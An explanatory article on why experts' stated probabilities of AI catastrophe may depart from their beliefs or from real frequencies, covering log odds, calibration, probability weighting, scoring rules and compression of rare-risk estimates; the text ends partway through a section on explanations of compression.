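# How stated probabilities depart from beliefs and frequencies in expert estimates of AI risk

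## From a belief to a stated probability

Expert estimates of AI risk are numbers, usually percentages, that AI researchers, laboratory staff and forecasters give when asked how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a disaster on that scale. People informally call this number a "p(doom)". Survey teams have collected these estimates since 2016, journalists ask for them in interviews, and the published figures cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, at below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, at 99.9%. Readers tend to treat each figure as a measurement of what the person believes, and sometimes of the danger itself. Either reading can be systematically wrong if stated numbers do not rise and fall with beliefs, or with how often such events happen.

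In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues what probability they put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ..." (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Suppose one respondent answered 5%, which was also the median. What can a reader infer from that answer?

It is hard to tell what the respondent believes from her answer of 5%. She may have worked through the arguments and settled on that figure, or she may have felt that the danger was small but real and typed a number that seemed to fit. She may have had disempowerment in mind and think extinction itself far less likely. The question also set no deadline, so her 5% could cover this century or all of the future. Figures from laboratory researchers also differ in the period they cover. *Will AI kill us all—or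 just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites one for extinction within a decade, one with no date, and one for the next three years, conditional on there being no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Elicitation is the procedure that turns a person's belief into a stated probability. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes it as expressing an expert's knowledge in the form of probabilities, and warns that doing it well takes more than asking experts what they think. A stated probability differs from a percentage of respondents, though the two often appear side by side in news reports. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that 78% of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The 78% is the share of experts who agreed, and none of them gave a probability in that part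 of the survey.

### Odds and log odds

Percentages are a poor scale for small risks. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p/(1−p)). The logistic function, p = 1/(1+e^−x), converts log odds x back to a probability.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
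|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 1 in a million | 1 to 999,999 | −13.82 |

On a chart from 0 to 100%, 1% and 0.01% lie less than one percentage point apart, about the thickness of a drawn line, and a respondent using a slider could hardly choose between them. In log odds they are −4.60 and −9.21, as far apart as 50% and 99%. Even ordinary risks require a scale that separates such small probabilities, because, as *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency* notes, the relative frequencies of different causes of death span six orders of magnitude.

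Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, also gives a deeper justification for the log scale. In odds form, the rule multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a given piece of evidence shifts a person's log odds by the same amount wherever she started. Someone at 1% should come down to 0.01% only if she sees evidence about a hundred times more likely if the event isn't coming than if it is. Someone at exactly 0% has log odds of minus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence should ever change her estimate, which is one reason to be suspicious of literal zeros in survey data. *Probabilistic Inference* adopts a formula for distorted probabilities from the psychologists Zhang and Maloney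 that is a straight line on this scale.

The choice of scale changes how a spread of opinion looks. Hanania, a political commentator, reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in a December 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers put the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half put it at 10% or less, and three quarters put it at 25% or less. In percentage points, the more worried half looks more divided, because the upper quartile is 15 points above the median while the lower quartile is 9 points below it. In log odds, the less worried half looks more divided, because the lower quartile is 2.4 below the median while the upper quartile is 1.1 above it.

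Log odds suit questions about evidence and belief, but percentages are better for comparing expected harm. Expected deaths are proportional to probability, so going from 50% to 51% adds as many of them as going from 0 to 1%.

### From evidence to decision

Several steps between what a researcher has seen and what a government does with her 5% estimate can be nonlinear, meaning that equal changes in the input do not produce equal changes in the output.

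Errors can arise before an expert puts a number on her belief, while she is forming it from evidence. Suppose she starts at 1% and then reads a test result that is ten times as likely if the world is headed for catastrophe as if it isn't. Bayes' rule would take her to about 9%, but she moves only to 3%. She could also move too far. O'Hagan describes the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event more probable when instances come easily to mind, and a week of news about runaway AI agents could have this effect on her.

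Turning a belief into a number is a separate step from forming it, and many experts admit they do it loosely. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In a small experiment, O'Hagan asked people on his training courses to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow, a trip of 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some were first asked for a journey time they were 95% confident of beating, and others for a time they were "almost sure" of beating. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. People adjusted only when they were then asked the other question, moving up or down from their first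 answer. O'Hagan stresses that this was one small sample. If the result holds up, "5%" and "almost none" can express the same state of mind, and which one people state depends on the question.

Somebody then combines the individual numbers into one. If three researchers answer 1%, 5% and 50%, their median is 5% and their mean is 18.7%. Averaging their log odds and converting back gives 7.5%. All three are valid summaries of the same answers. In the 2023 survey, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the next round, fielded in December 2024, the median doubled to 10% while the mean rose only to 18.3%. A headline writer could therefore have reported either a doubling or hardly any change. O'Hagan asks of all such aggregates, "Whose probability distribution is this?" A mathematical average is nobody's belief,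 and it can differ from the individual answers even when every respondent reported her own belief perfectly.

The last distortion comes when someone acts on the stated probability. Two groups at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI harm, and the experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. (Catastrophe meant, for instance, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, a much lower bar than extinction.) Many risk-governance frameworks deem a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, and such a level would normally trigger compulsory mitigation. Under a rule like that, raising an estimate from 9% to 11% triggers mitigation, but raising it further to 40% has no added effect. A modest inflation of small probabilities at an earlier step, such as reporting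 a belief of 6% as 11%, can therefore decide the policy. People also distort probabilities when they make choices, so someone may believe 1%, report 1%, and still pay for protection as if the chance were 5%.

### Two standards of correctness

Whether the researcher's 5% was correct depends on what it should match. Fidelity is agreement between the stated number and her own belief, and calibration is agreement with frequencies.

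Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the events she gives a 10% probability happen.

Meteorologists have long kept the standards separate, probably because they can check their forecasts daily. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, uses "consistency" for the match between a forecaster's judgement and her forecast, and "quality" for the match between the forecast and the weather. (He adds "value", the benefit to people who act on the forecast.) A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain but announces 50%, to avoid blame if it rains, fails on consistency. If it then rains on half of such days, her announcements are better calibrated than her beliefs. A forecast can therefore meet one standard and fail the other, so calling an estimate "biased" is unclear unless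 the standard is named.

The standards also differ in whether anyone can apply them to an event like extinction. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), in *Calibration of probabilities*, start from the view that a probability is a degree of belief, an internal state with no "correct" value in the world to compare it with. A single outcome cannot refute it, so a person who gives a proposition a probability of .7 may have judged perfectly well even if it proves false. But if she gives .7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with her judgements. Calibration is a property of many judgements taken together, so an estimate for extinction alone can't be checked for calibration.

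A single outcome would tell us little about which estimate was better. Suppose one researcher gives a 5% probability of human extinction by 2100 and another gives 1%. They have then given survival probabilities of 95% and 99%, so survival would favour the second estimate by a ratio of only 99 to 95, or about 1.04 to 1. Extinction would favour the first estimate by five to one, but no one would be alive to compare them.

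Fidelity is easier to check, because the questioner can go back to the respondent and ask whether she still agrees when her answer is restated as "1 in 20" or "a 95% chance that it never happens". For uncertain quantities, O'Hagan describes a similar check in which the facilitator asks the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside the range she called plausible. She should widen the range only if she would readily accept the report. Such checks can expose very large failures. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, so at least one of the formats cannot have conveyed what those people believed.

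A stated probability can match a belief only so closely, since the belief itself may be imprecise. Gosling (2008) assumes that experts cannot articulate their beliefs with absolute precision and examines what follows for statistical modelling. A researcher who says 5% might accept 3% or 8% just as readily. Her stated number is then faithful to her belief if it falls within the range she would endorse on reflection, which would still rule out 0.01%.

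A researcher's calibration can be checked indirectly by scoring her on other AI questions that do resolve. This helps, but it assumes that her habits carry over from questions like next year's benchmark scores to the fate of humanity. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found a subtler obstacle. A person with coherent beliefs should always expect her forecasts to turn out calibrated if she learns every earlier outcome before making each new forecast. Without that feedback, and for a set of events that she regards as interchangeable, she should expect calibration only if she also sees the events as independent. Long-range AI forecasts tend to lack both the feedback and the independence. Suppose a researcher gives 10% to each of twenty AI disasters because she thinks they all depend on whether engineers can control advanced systems. She expects either hardly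 any of them or nearly all of them to happen, so she would be surprised to see exactly two, the perfectly calibrated result.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

Many calibration experiments use questions unlike the one about extinction. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, a report on research for the US Office of Naval Research, opens with a typical item: which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal? The participant picks a canal and then states the probability that her pick is right. That number expresses confidence in her own knowledge. It has a floor of 50%, because anyone who thought her pick less likely than that to be right should switch canals. The probability of extinction has no such floor, and a 50% estimate of it is an alarming forecast, not a way of saying that one doesn't know.

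Hinton's remarks also show another kind of confidence, which is how firmly someone holds a number. He has little faith in any estimate, but his own is still 10%. His low confidence means that he should be ready to revise the figure substantially on new evidence, not that the figure should be closer to 50%.

Confusing overconfidence with compression can reverse the direction of a correction. A researcher who answers "no" to the extinction question with 95% confidence has in effect given extinction a 5% probability. Suppose people like her are right on only 85% of the questions where they claim 95% confidence. That is overconfidence, which Kadane and Lichtenstein describe as a pervasive finding, and if it carried over to this question, her 5% should rise toward 15%. But people often overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, according to *The confidence-noise confidence-boost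 (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*. If this pattern, compression, affected her answer, her 5% should fall. The two patterns can't both hold at the same point on the scale for the same set of questions, though they can easily hold for different sets. We can't tell from her 5% alone whether the extinction question behaves more like a canal question or more like an estimate of a rare event.

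## Probability weighting in choices and in bets

The best-known evidence that people treat small probabilities as if they were larger comes from choices between gambles. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of such choices, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and takes the gamble with the highest total. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) replaced each probability with a decision weight, a number for how strongly the probability affects the choice. Probability weighting means that these weights do not rise in proportion to the probabilities.

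Kahneman and Tversky gave students and university faculty hypothetical choices in Israeli pounds. In one, 72% of the 72 respondents preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 pounds to a sure gain of 5 pounds, the gamble's average payoff. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 pounds for certain. The majority choices resemble buying a lottery ticket in the first case and insurance in the second. Each additional pound presumably matters a little less than the one before, so 5,000 pounds is worth less than a thousand times as much as 5. People would then prefer the gamble only if they gave its 1-in-1,000 chance a weight above 0.001.

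The weight people give a probability also changes abruptly near zero. Kahneman and Tversky borrow an example in which someone forced to play Russian roulette can pay to remove one bullet from the gun. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, though either purchase lowers the probability of death by the same amount, 1/6.

### How lottery choices yield a curve

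To estimate the whole curve, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions each. A computer displayed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and otherwise $50, together with seven sure amounts. The student marked which of the seven she would rather have than the gamble. Seven more closely spaced amounts then narrowed the range, and the midpoint between the lowest amount she accepted and the highest she refused became her cash equivalent for that gamble. Every student received a flat $25 whatever she chose. (In the experimenters' experience, paying people according to their choices made little difference.)

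The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payoff. The students undervalued likely gains. On the fitted curve, a 71% chance of $200 is only as attractive as a sure $100. Of the 25 students, 22 took risks to win unlikely gains or escape likely losses, but avoided risk when gains were likely or losses were unlikely. The cash values the students gave the same gamble in different sessions had an average correlation of only 0.55, so the curve describes the group better than it describes any one student.

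Tversky and Kahneman summarised the choices with this formula for the weight w of a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values of γ raise the weights of small probabilities and lower those of moderate and large ones. The median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a gain, 0.01^0.61 is 0.0603 and 0.99^0.61 is 0.9939. Their sum, 1.0541, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.0903. Dividing 0.0603 by 1.0903 gives a weight of about 5.5%. The same steps give about 4.0% for a 1% chance of a loss.

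*The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) uses assumptions about which preferences go together to derive a different formula: w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1. Its crossover point, the probability that the curve leaves unchanged, is always 1/e, or about 37%. The table compares the 1992 curve for gains with Prelec's curve at α = 0.65, which he uses to illustrate small probabilities.

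| Probability | Weight, Tversky and Kahneman | Weight, Prelec |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.02% | 0.40% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.5% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 95.1% |

The two formulas give similar weights down to about 1%, but at one in a million they differ by a factor of 18. Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonably good fit only between 5% and 95%, so even the 1% example is an extrapolation of their formula. The median cash equivalents at 1% were uneven too. Students equated a 1% risk of losing $200 with a sure loss of about $3, which is 1.5 times the average loss, and a 1% risk of losing $400 with a sure loss of $14, which is 3.5 times the average.

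Prelec wanted his curve to capture the feeling that two chances in a million are no different from one. At α = 0.65, doubling the chance from one in a million to two raises its weight by only 20%. But people may also ignore such a chance entirely. Kahneman and Tversky expected highly unlikely events to be "either ignored or overweighted", and a smooth curve can't represent both.

### From lottery tickets to survey answers

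It is tempting to apply the weighting curve directly to estimates of AI risk. The argument would run as follows:

1. People overweight small probabilities.
2. AI researchers are people, and most of them think extinction from AI improbable.
3. The percentage that a researcher gives in a survey is the weight she attaches to extinction.
4. Therefore her percentage is higher than the probability she believes.

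This reasoning would reduce the 5% median in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues to about 0.8%, the probability that corresponds to a weight of 5% on the 1992 curve for gains.

The first premise is well supported for moderately small probabilities, and the second is plausible, given the medians. The argument fails at the third premise. In the lottery experiments, the experimenters printed the probabilities, so the participants knew them. A student who valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10 would still have said "1%" if asked how likely she was to win. The experimenters calculated her weight of roughly 5% from her choices, and she never reported it.

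Kahneman and Tversky write that decision weights are not probabilities and should not be read as degrees of belief. Their example is a fair coin. Any reasonable person puts the probability of heads at 50%, and can show this by being equally willing to bet on heads or tails. Yet the decision weight inferred from her choices is probably lower than 50% (42% on the 1992 curve).

Reading survey answers as weights also leads to contradictions. A researcher who believes that extinction has a 1% chance would answer 5.5% if she reported its weight. If the questionnaire asked about survival instead, she would report the weight of a 99% chance, which is 91.2% and leaves 8.8% for extinction. The curve therefore distorts the same belief in two different ways and gives no reason to prefer either one. Anyone trying to recover her belief would first have to decide whether she had weighted the chance of extinction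 or of survival.

Part of the confusion comes from two similar words, overweighting and overestimation. The first means giving an event more influence on a choice than its probability warrants, and the second means judging it more probable than it is. Kahneman and Tversky warn against confusing the two, and add that people commonly overestimate the probability of rare events. Researchers' estimates could therefore still be too high, but the evidence would have to come from studies of the probabilities people state, which compression may affect, rather than from lottery prices. Such overestimation would also be a failure of calibration, whereas the argument's conclusion is about fidelity.

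### Judging first, weighting afterwards

People making decisions about AI catastrophe don't know its probability, so a theory of choices with known probabilities must be extended before it can describe those decisions. In *Weighing Risk and Uncertainty*, Tversky and Fox (1995) extend probability weighting to events whose probabilities people don't know. They propose that an event has more impact on a choice when it turns an impossibility into a possibility, or a possibility into a certainty, than when it only makes a possibility more or less likely.

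Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, describe choice under uncertainty in two stages. A person first judges how probable an event is, then weights that judged probability as she would the known odds of a lottery. A prospect that pays x if event A happens has the value v(x) × w(P(A)), where v(x) is what the payment is worth to her, w is the weighting function, and P(A) is the judged probability. In the model, judged probabilities follow support theory, in which the probability people assign to an event depends on how it is described.

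Fox and Tversky tested the model with bets on the 1995 professional basketball playoffs in one study and on economic indicators in a simulated economy in another. Participants valued the bets and judged the probabilities of the events, so the experimenters could check whether the judgements, once weighted, predicted the valuations. The results fitted the two-stage model and conflicted with the classical theory. Wu and Gonzalez (1999), in *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty*, likewise separate the nonlinearity in judging an event's probability from the nonlinearity in weighting that judgement.

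Misjudging a probability and then overweighting it can compound. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance of some AI accident, but a researcher judges it to be 3%. On the 1992 curve, 3% receives a weight of about 10%, so she would buy protection as if the chance were ten times what the evidence supports. A survey that asked for her probability would record 3%. To correct that answer, an analyst would need to know that she had overestimated the chance by a factor of three. Using the weighting curve to correct it would be a mistake, because the weighting occurs only when she makes a choice.

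The two-stage account uses people's judged probabilities as measures of their beliefs. That is reasonable for predicting bets, but it means the experiments can't establish that stated probabilities match beliefs. They do show that a stated probability is closer to belief than a decision weight is.

### Bets and payments for accuracy

Probability weighting can affect an estimate when someone infers a belief from a choice. Suppose a researcher believes that an AI system has a 1% chance of passing a test by December, and a colleague offers her a ticket that pays $100 if it does. If she weights the chance as the students did in 1992 and values money in proportion to the amount, she will pay up to $5.50. Someone who reads that price as her probability will conclude that she believes the chance is 5.5%.

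Prices can also depend on how expert the bettor feels. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that people who consider themselves knowledgeable about a subject prefer betting on their own judgement to betting on a chance event they think equally likely, and pay a significant premium to do so. An AI researcher might therefore pay more for a ticket on an AI event than for a lottery ticket, even if she thinks both are equally likely to win.

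Experimenters often use payments of another kind, which are meant to make honesty the best policy. A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability she states and what then happens. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, calls such a rule proper if stating her true probability gives her the highest expected payment. The quadratic rule is a classic example. One version pays $100 minus a penalty, which is $100 × (1 − r)² if the event happens and $100 × r² if it doesn't, where r is the stated probability. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 10% chance faces these payments:

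| Stated probability | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $90.00 |
| 5% | $9.75 | $99.75 | $90.75 |
| 10% | $19 | $99 | $91.00 |
| 20% | $36 | $96 | $90.00 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75.00 |

Under a quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes 10% has the highest expected payment when she states 10%, and any other answer costs her $100 times the square of her error. The penalty is therefore tiny when both the belief and the answer are small probabilities. Someone who believes 1% and says 5% loses 16 cents on average, and someone who believes 0.01% and says 1% loses about one cent, though the answer is a hundred times too high. The rule gives forecasters very little reason to think carefully about the small probabilities on which AI experts differ widely.

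The case for honesty also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected payment. If she is risk averse, she may dislike gambling between $99 and $19 and move her answer toward 50%, which guarantees $75. Kiefer notes that proper scoring rules typically fail to produce accurate answers from risk-averse people.

Probability weighting has a similar effect, and the 1992 curve shows how large it could be. The forecaster whose belief is 10% has a 90% chance of the better payment, as long as she states less than 50%. The curve gives that chance a weight of 71%. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, the weights in a gamble with only gains add up to 100%, so the worse payment gets the remaining 29%. If she values money in proportion to the amount, her best answer is then 29%, almost three times her belief. A belief of 1% becomes an answer of about 9%, and anyone whose belief is between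 about 36% and 64% does best to answer exactly 50%. These numbers are calculated from the fitted curve for a forecaster who responds perfectly to the payments, and no experiment has produced them.

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues devised a correction for such distortions in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* (2009). The experimenter first applies the scoring rule to events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, and records what each person states. Suppose someone states 29% for an event that she knows has a 10% chance. If she later states 29% for an event of unknown probability, such as snow having fallen in Amsterdam in March 1861 (an example from the study's instructions), the experimenter can correct that answer to 10%. The correction requires no assumption about which theory of choice describes the person.

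Offerman and colleagues showed in an experiment that the method is feasible, but it is laborious because every forecaster needs her own translation table. It also can't distinguish between beliefs that all lead a forecaster to answer 50%. The method recovers the known chance that she treats as equivalent to the uncertain event. That chance may differ from her belief if, as Heath and Tversky found, she prefers to bet on subjects she knows well.

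Forecasters can also be paid in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in dollars. Under the quadratic rule above, a forecaster who states 10% would receive a 99% chance of the prize if the event doesn't happen and a 19% chance if it does. Because she either wins the prize or doesn't, her attitude to risk should in theory no longer matter, and she should state whatever probability gives her the best overall chance of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule and found that information about the incentives made people depart further from truthful answers, systematically shifting their reports toward the centre of the scale. Payments designed to remove distortion can therefore inflate the stated probability of an event that a forecaster thinks unlikely.

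### Unpaid answers and risks learned from experience

Most surveys of AI risk don't pay respondents for accuracy, so respondents have no scoring rule to hedge against and the corrections for risk attitudes don't apply. Without that incentive, respondents may also take less care, but carelessness doesn't shift estimates in a consistent direction, so a weighting curve can't describe it.

A respondent can still treat her answer as a choice. She might state 5% when she believes 1% because she expects regulators to ignore anything lower. Since she is weighing the consequences of different answers, prospect theory could help explain why she thinks it worthwhile to exaggerate. But researchers couldn't use it to recover her belief, because the size of the exaggeration would depend on what she expects her readers to do.

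Participants in the lottery studies read the probabilities, and they tended to overweight small ones. In studies of decisions from experience, people instead learn about the options by trying them repeatedly, and they often choose as if rare outcomes counted for less than their probabilities warrant. The thesis *Decisions from Experience and from Description* considers several explanations, including sampling error, which could account for part of this. Someone who tries an option 20 times, with a 1% chance of disaster each time, has an 82% chance of never seeing the disaster, so she may neglect it because she doesn't know it exists. The thesis also re-examines the harder question of whether people underweight rare events that they have seen.

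AI researchers learn about the risk of extinction from both description and experience. They read arguments and percentages, much as lottery players read odds, and they have spent their careers working with systems that have never caused it. Reading the estimates could lead them to give the risk too much weight in their decisions, while years without a catastrophe could lead them to give it too little.

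## Why stated probabilities are pulled toward the middle of the scale

Compression also appears when people simply state how probable or frequent something is, with no gamble to value and no payment to hedge. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, compared many cognitive, perceptual and motor tasks and found very similar distortions across them. They describe these distortions with one formula, the linear-in-log-odds model:

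log odds of the report = γ × log odds of the true value + (1 − γ) × log odds of the crossover point

The true value is whatever the stated probability should match. In a laboratory, it is usually a proportion the experimenter has set. For an AI researcher, it could be her own belief, in which case the formula describes how her stated probability departs from that belief, or the frequency of such events, in which case it describes poor calibration.

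The slope, γ, controls how strongly a person's reports respond to the true probability. At γ = 1 she reports the true value. Between 0 and 1 her reports are compressed, and at 0 she gives the same answer to every question. Above 1 she exaggerates, reporting small probabilities too low and large ones too high. The crossover point is the one value she reports correctly whatever her slope.

If two researchers have the same slope γ and the same crossover, the gap between their reports in log odds is γ times the gap in log odds between their true values. The crossover shifts both reports by the same amount on this scale, so it doesn't affect the gap.

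### A worked example

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the crossover is 50%. The log odds of 50% are 0, so the second term disappears and the report has half the log odds of the true value. For a true value of 1%, the steps are:

1. The log odds of 1% are −4.60.
2. Half of that is −2.30.
3. Converting back, 1/(1 + e^2.30) is about 9%.

Halving the log odds turns a true value of 1 in 10,000 (log odds −9.21) into a report of about 1% (log odds −4.61), a hundredfold overstatement. The overstatement is ninefold for a true value of 1%.

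If the crossover moves to 10%, whose log odds are −2.20, the second term becomes 0.5 × −2.20, or −1.10. A true value of 1% then has reported log odds of −2.30 − 1.10 = −3.40, which is a reported probability of 3.2%. The table keeps γ at 0.5 and varies only the crossover.

| True value | Report, crossover 50% | Report, crossover 10% | Report, crossover 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 0.33% | 0.10% |
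| 1% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 18.7% | 7.1% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 75% | 50% | 23% |

A person with a true value of 5% overstates it almost fourfold if her crossover is 50%, and understates it by more than half if her crossover is 1%. To tell whether a small stated probability is too high, one therefore has to know both that people compress their answers and where the crossover lies, which need not be near 50%.

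### Judged causes of death

Researchers can check people's judgements of rare events against mortality statistics. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) chose 41 causes of death in the United States, from botulism to heart disease. They recruited 111 people through a student newspaper at the University of Oregon and 77 members of the local League of Women Voters, whom they regarded as some of the best-informed citizens in town. Each participant saw 106 pairs of causes, picked the more likely cause in each pair, and wrote down how many times more likely it was.

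Participants could generally pick the more common cause of death if it killed at least twice as many people as the other. They were much worse at judging the size of the difference, and tended to underestimate ratios above 50 to 1. Stroke killed about 102,000 times as many people as botulism, but the students' average answer was 106 times. Being well informed helped only a little. League members picked the right cause 77% of the time and students 71%, but the League members' ratios were not significantly closer to the truth.

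A wrong ratio doesn't reveal which of the two causes the person misjudged, so Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 74 other people for the yearly number of deaths from each cause. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. After dropping four people with implausible answers, they had these average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers):

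| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate, group given 50,000 | Estimate, group given 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| All disease | 1,740,450 | 80,779 | 97,701 |

Between botulism and all disease, actual deaths rise about 870,000-fold. The estimates rise about 210-fold in one group and 1,100-fold in the other. On a logarithmic scale those are slopes of roughly 0.4 and 0.5, so the γ of 0.5 in the worked example is realistic for this task. (For events this rare, log odds and the logarithm of the frequency are practically interchangeable.)

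Compression was strongest among the rarest causes, so a single slope is only an approximation. Curved lines fitted both groups' estimates significantly better than straight ones. On the curve for the group given 50,000, a tenfold increase in actual deaths raises the estimate by only about half when deaths are around 10 a year, but more than fivefold when they are around 100,000.

The low crossover points may surprise anyone who wants to apply the study to AI risk. Estimates went from too high to too low at about 800 deaths a year in the group given 50,000 and, less clearly, at about 250 in the other. In a country of 205 million people, those are annual chances of about four in a million and one in a million. The estimates were therefore pulled toward the middle of a list of causes of death, which is very far from 50%. The largest risk on the list was disease as a whole, which killed 0.85%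 of the population each year, and both groups understated it about twentyfold. Participants thus underestimated a risk of nearly 1%, although people sometimes cite the study as evidence that the public overestimates small risks.

The crossover also depended on the questionnaire. The group given the larger number as a standard made larger estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, which Lichtenstein and colleagues attribute to anchoring, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust too little. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, also found that estimates depended on how the question was asked. They asked laypeople in four formally equivalent ways how lethal various maladies were. The order of the maladies was much the same in all four versions, but the absolute estimates varied enormously. People seem to know more about how risks rank than about how large they are.

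The 1978 participants also overestimated dramatic causes of death compared with others that were about as common. Both groups thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed 15 times as many. The local newspaper may have contributed, since it reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, even though suicides were more common. Warning another group of students about publicity and vividness did not improve their answers. This second bias can raise an estimate whatever the slope and crossover are, and it could affect estimates of human extinction by machines because that outcome is dramatic.

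According to *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, a British study, later research has consistently reported that people overestimate rare mortality risks and underestimate common ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that both biases also affect estimates for hazards that lack adequate statistics, such as nuclear waste disposal, and might be stronger there. They could not test this because their method requires a true frequency to compare with the answers.

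### Judged proportions of dots

In laboratory tasks, experimenters can show people the frequency itself, so uneven news coverage has no influence. Ren, Luo and Zhang (2021), in *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, showed 22 people sequences of orange and blue dots, with a new display every 150 milliseconds. When a sequence ended, participants estimated the percentage of one colour in the last display by clicking on a line from 0% to 100%. Most overstated small percentages and understated large ones.

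A few participants showed the opposite curve, with a slope γ above 1. Someone with a slope of 1.5 and a crossover of 50% would report 10% as 3.6% and 1% as 0.1%. Readers therefore can't infer from a group's slope which way any one member errs. In AI risk, they often want to interpret the estimate of one well-known researcher, whose slope nobody has measured.

The dot task is also limited in what it can show about rare events because its percentages ran only from 10% to 90%. In addition, participants started in the middle of the response line, so those who moved too little from there would have compressed their answers even if they had seen the dots correctly.

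Ota and Maloney (2024), in *Dissecting Bayes*, used a task closer to forecasting, in which participants had to infer a probability from a sample. Participants saw 5 or 30 points scattered on a screen, then two horizontal lines, and judged the probability that a new point from the same source would land between the lines. After each judgement, they saw ten new points, which showed them how well they had done. They still overestimated small and medium probabilities.

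Participants in this experiment also judged the upper and lower halves of some regions separately, and their answers for the halves systematically failed to add up to their answers for the whole. The linear-in-log-odds model implies this kind of failure. With a slope of 0.5 and a crossover of 50%, a person would report a 2% chance as 12.5%. If she split the event into two halves of 1% each, she would report 9.1% for each, or about 18% in total. Ota and Maloney judge that such errors would do little harm in common decision tasks, but those tasks rarely depend on whether a probability is 1% or 0.01%.

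### Three explanations of compression

Zhang and Maloney's formula describes compression but does not explain why it happens. The proposed explanations matter here because they lead to different predictions about who compresses their probabilities, by how much, and toward what value.

Zhang, Ren and Maloney (2020), in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, trace compression to the limited precision with which the brain represents probabilities. Their model, which Ren and colleagues set out in detail, has three parts:

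1. The brain represents a probability in log odds.
2. It can represent only a limited range of log odds, with some noise, and treats any value outside that range as if it were at the nearest end.
3. It allows for its own uncertainty by averaging the result with a fixed value, which gets more weight when the uncertainty is greater.

The use of log odds has some independent support. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* points out that people find the difference between 99% and 100% larger and easier to notice than the difference between 50% and 51%. On a scale with two ends, people seem to distinguish values best near both ends, just as they tell small whole numbers apart more easily than large ones.

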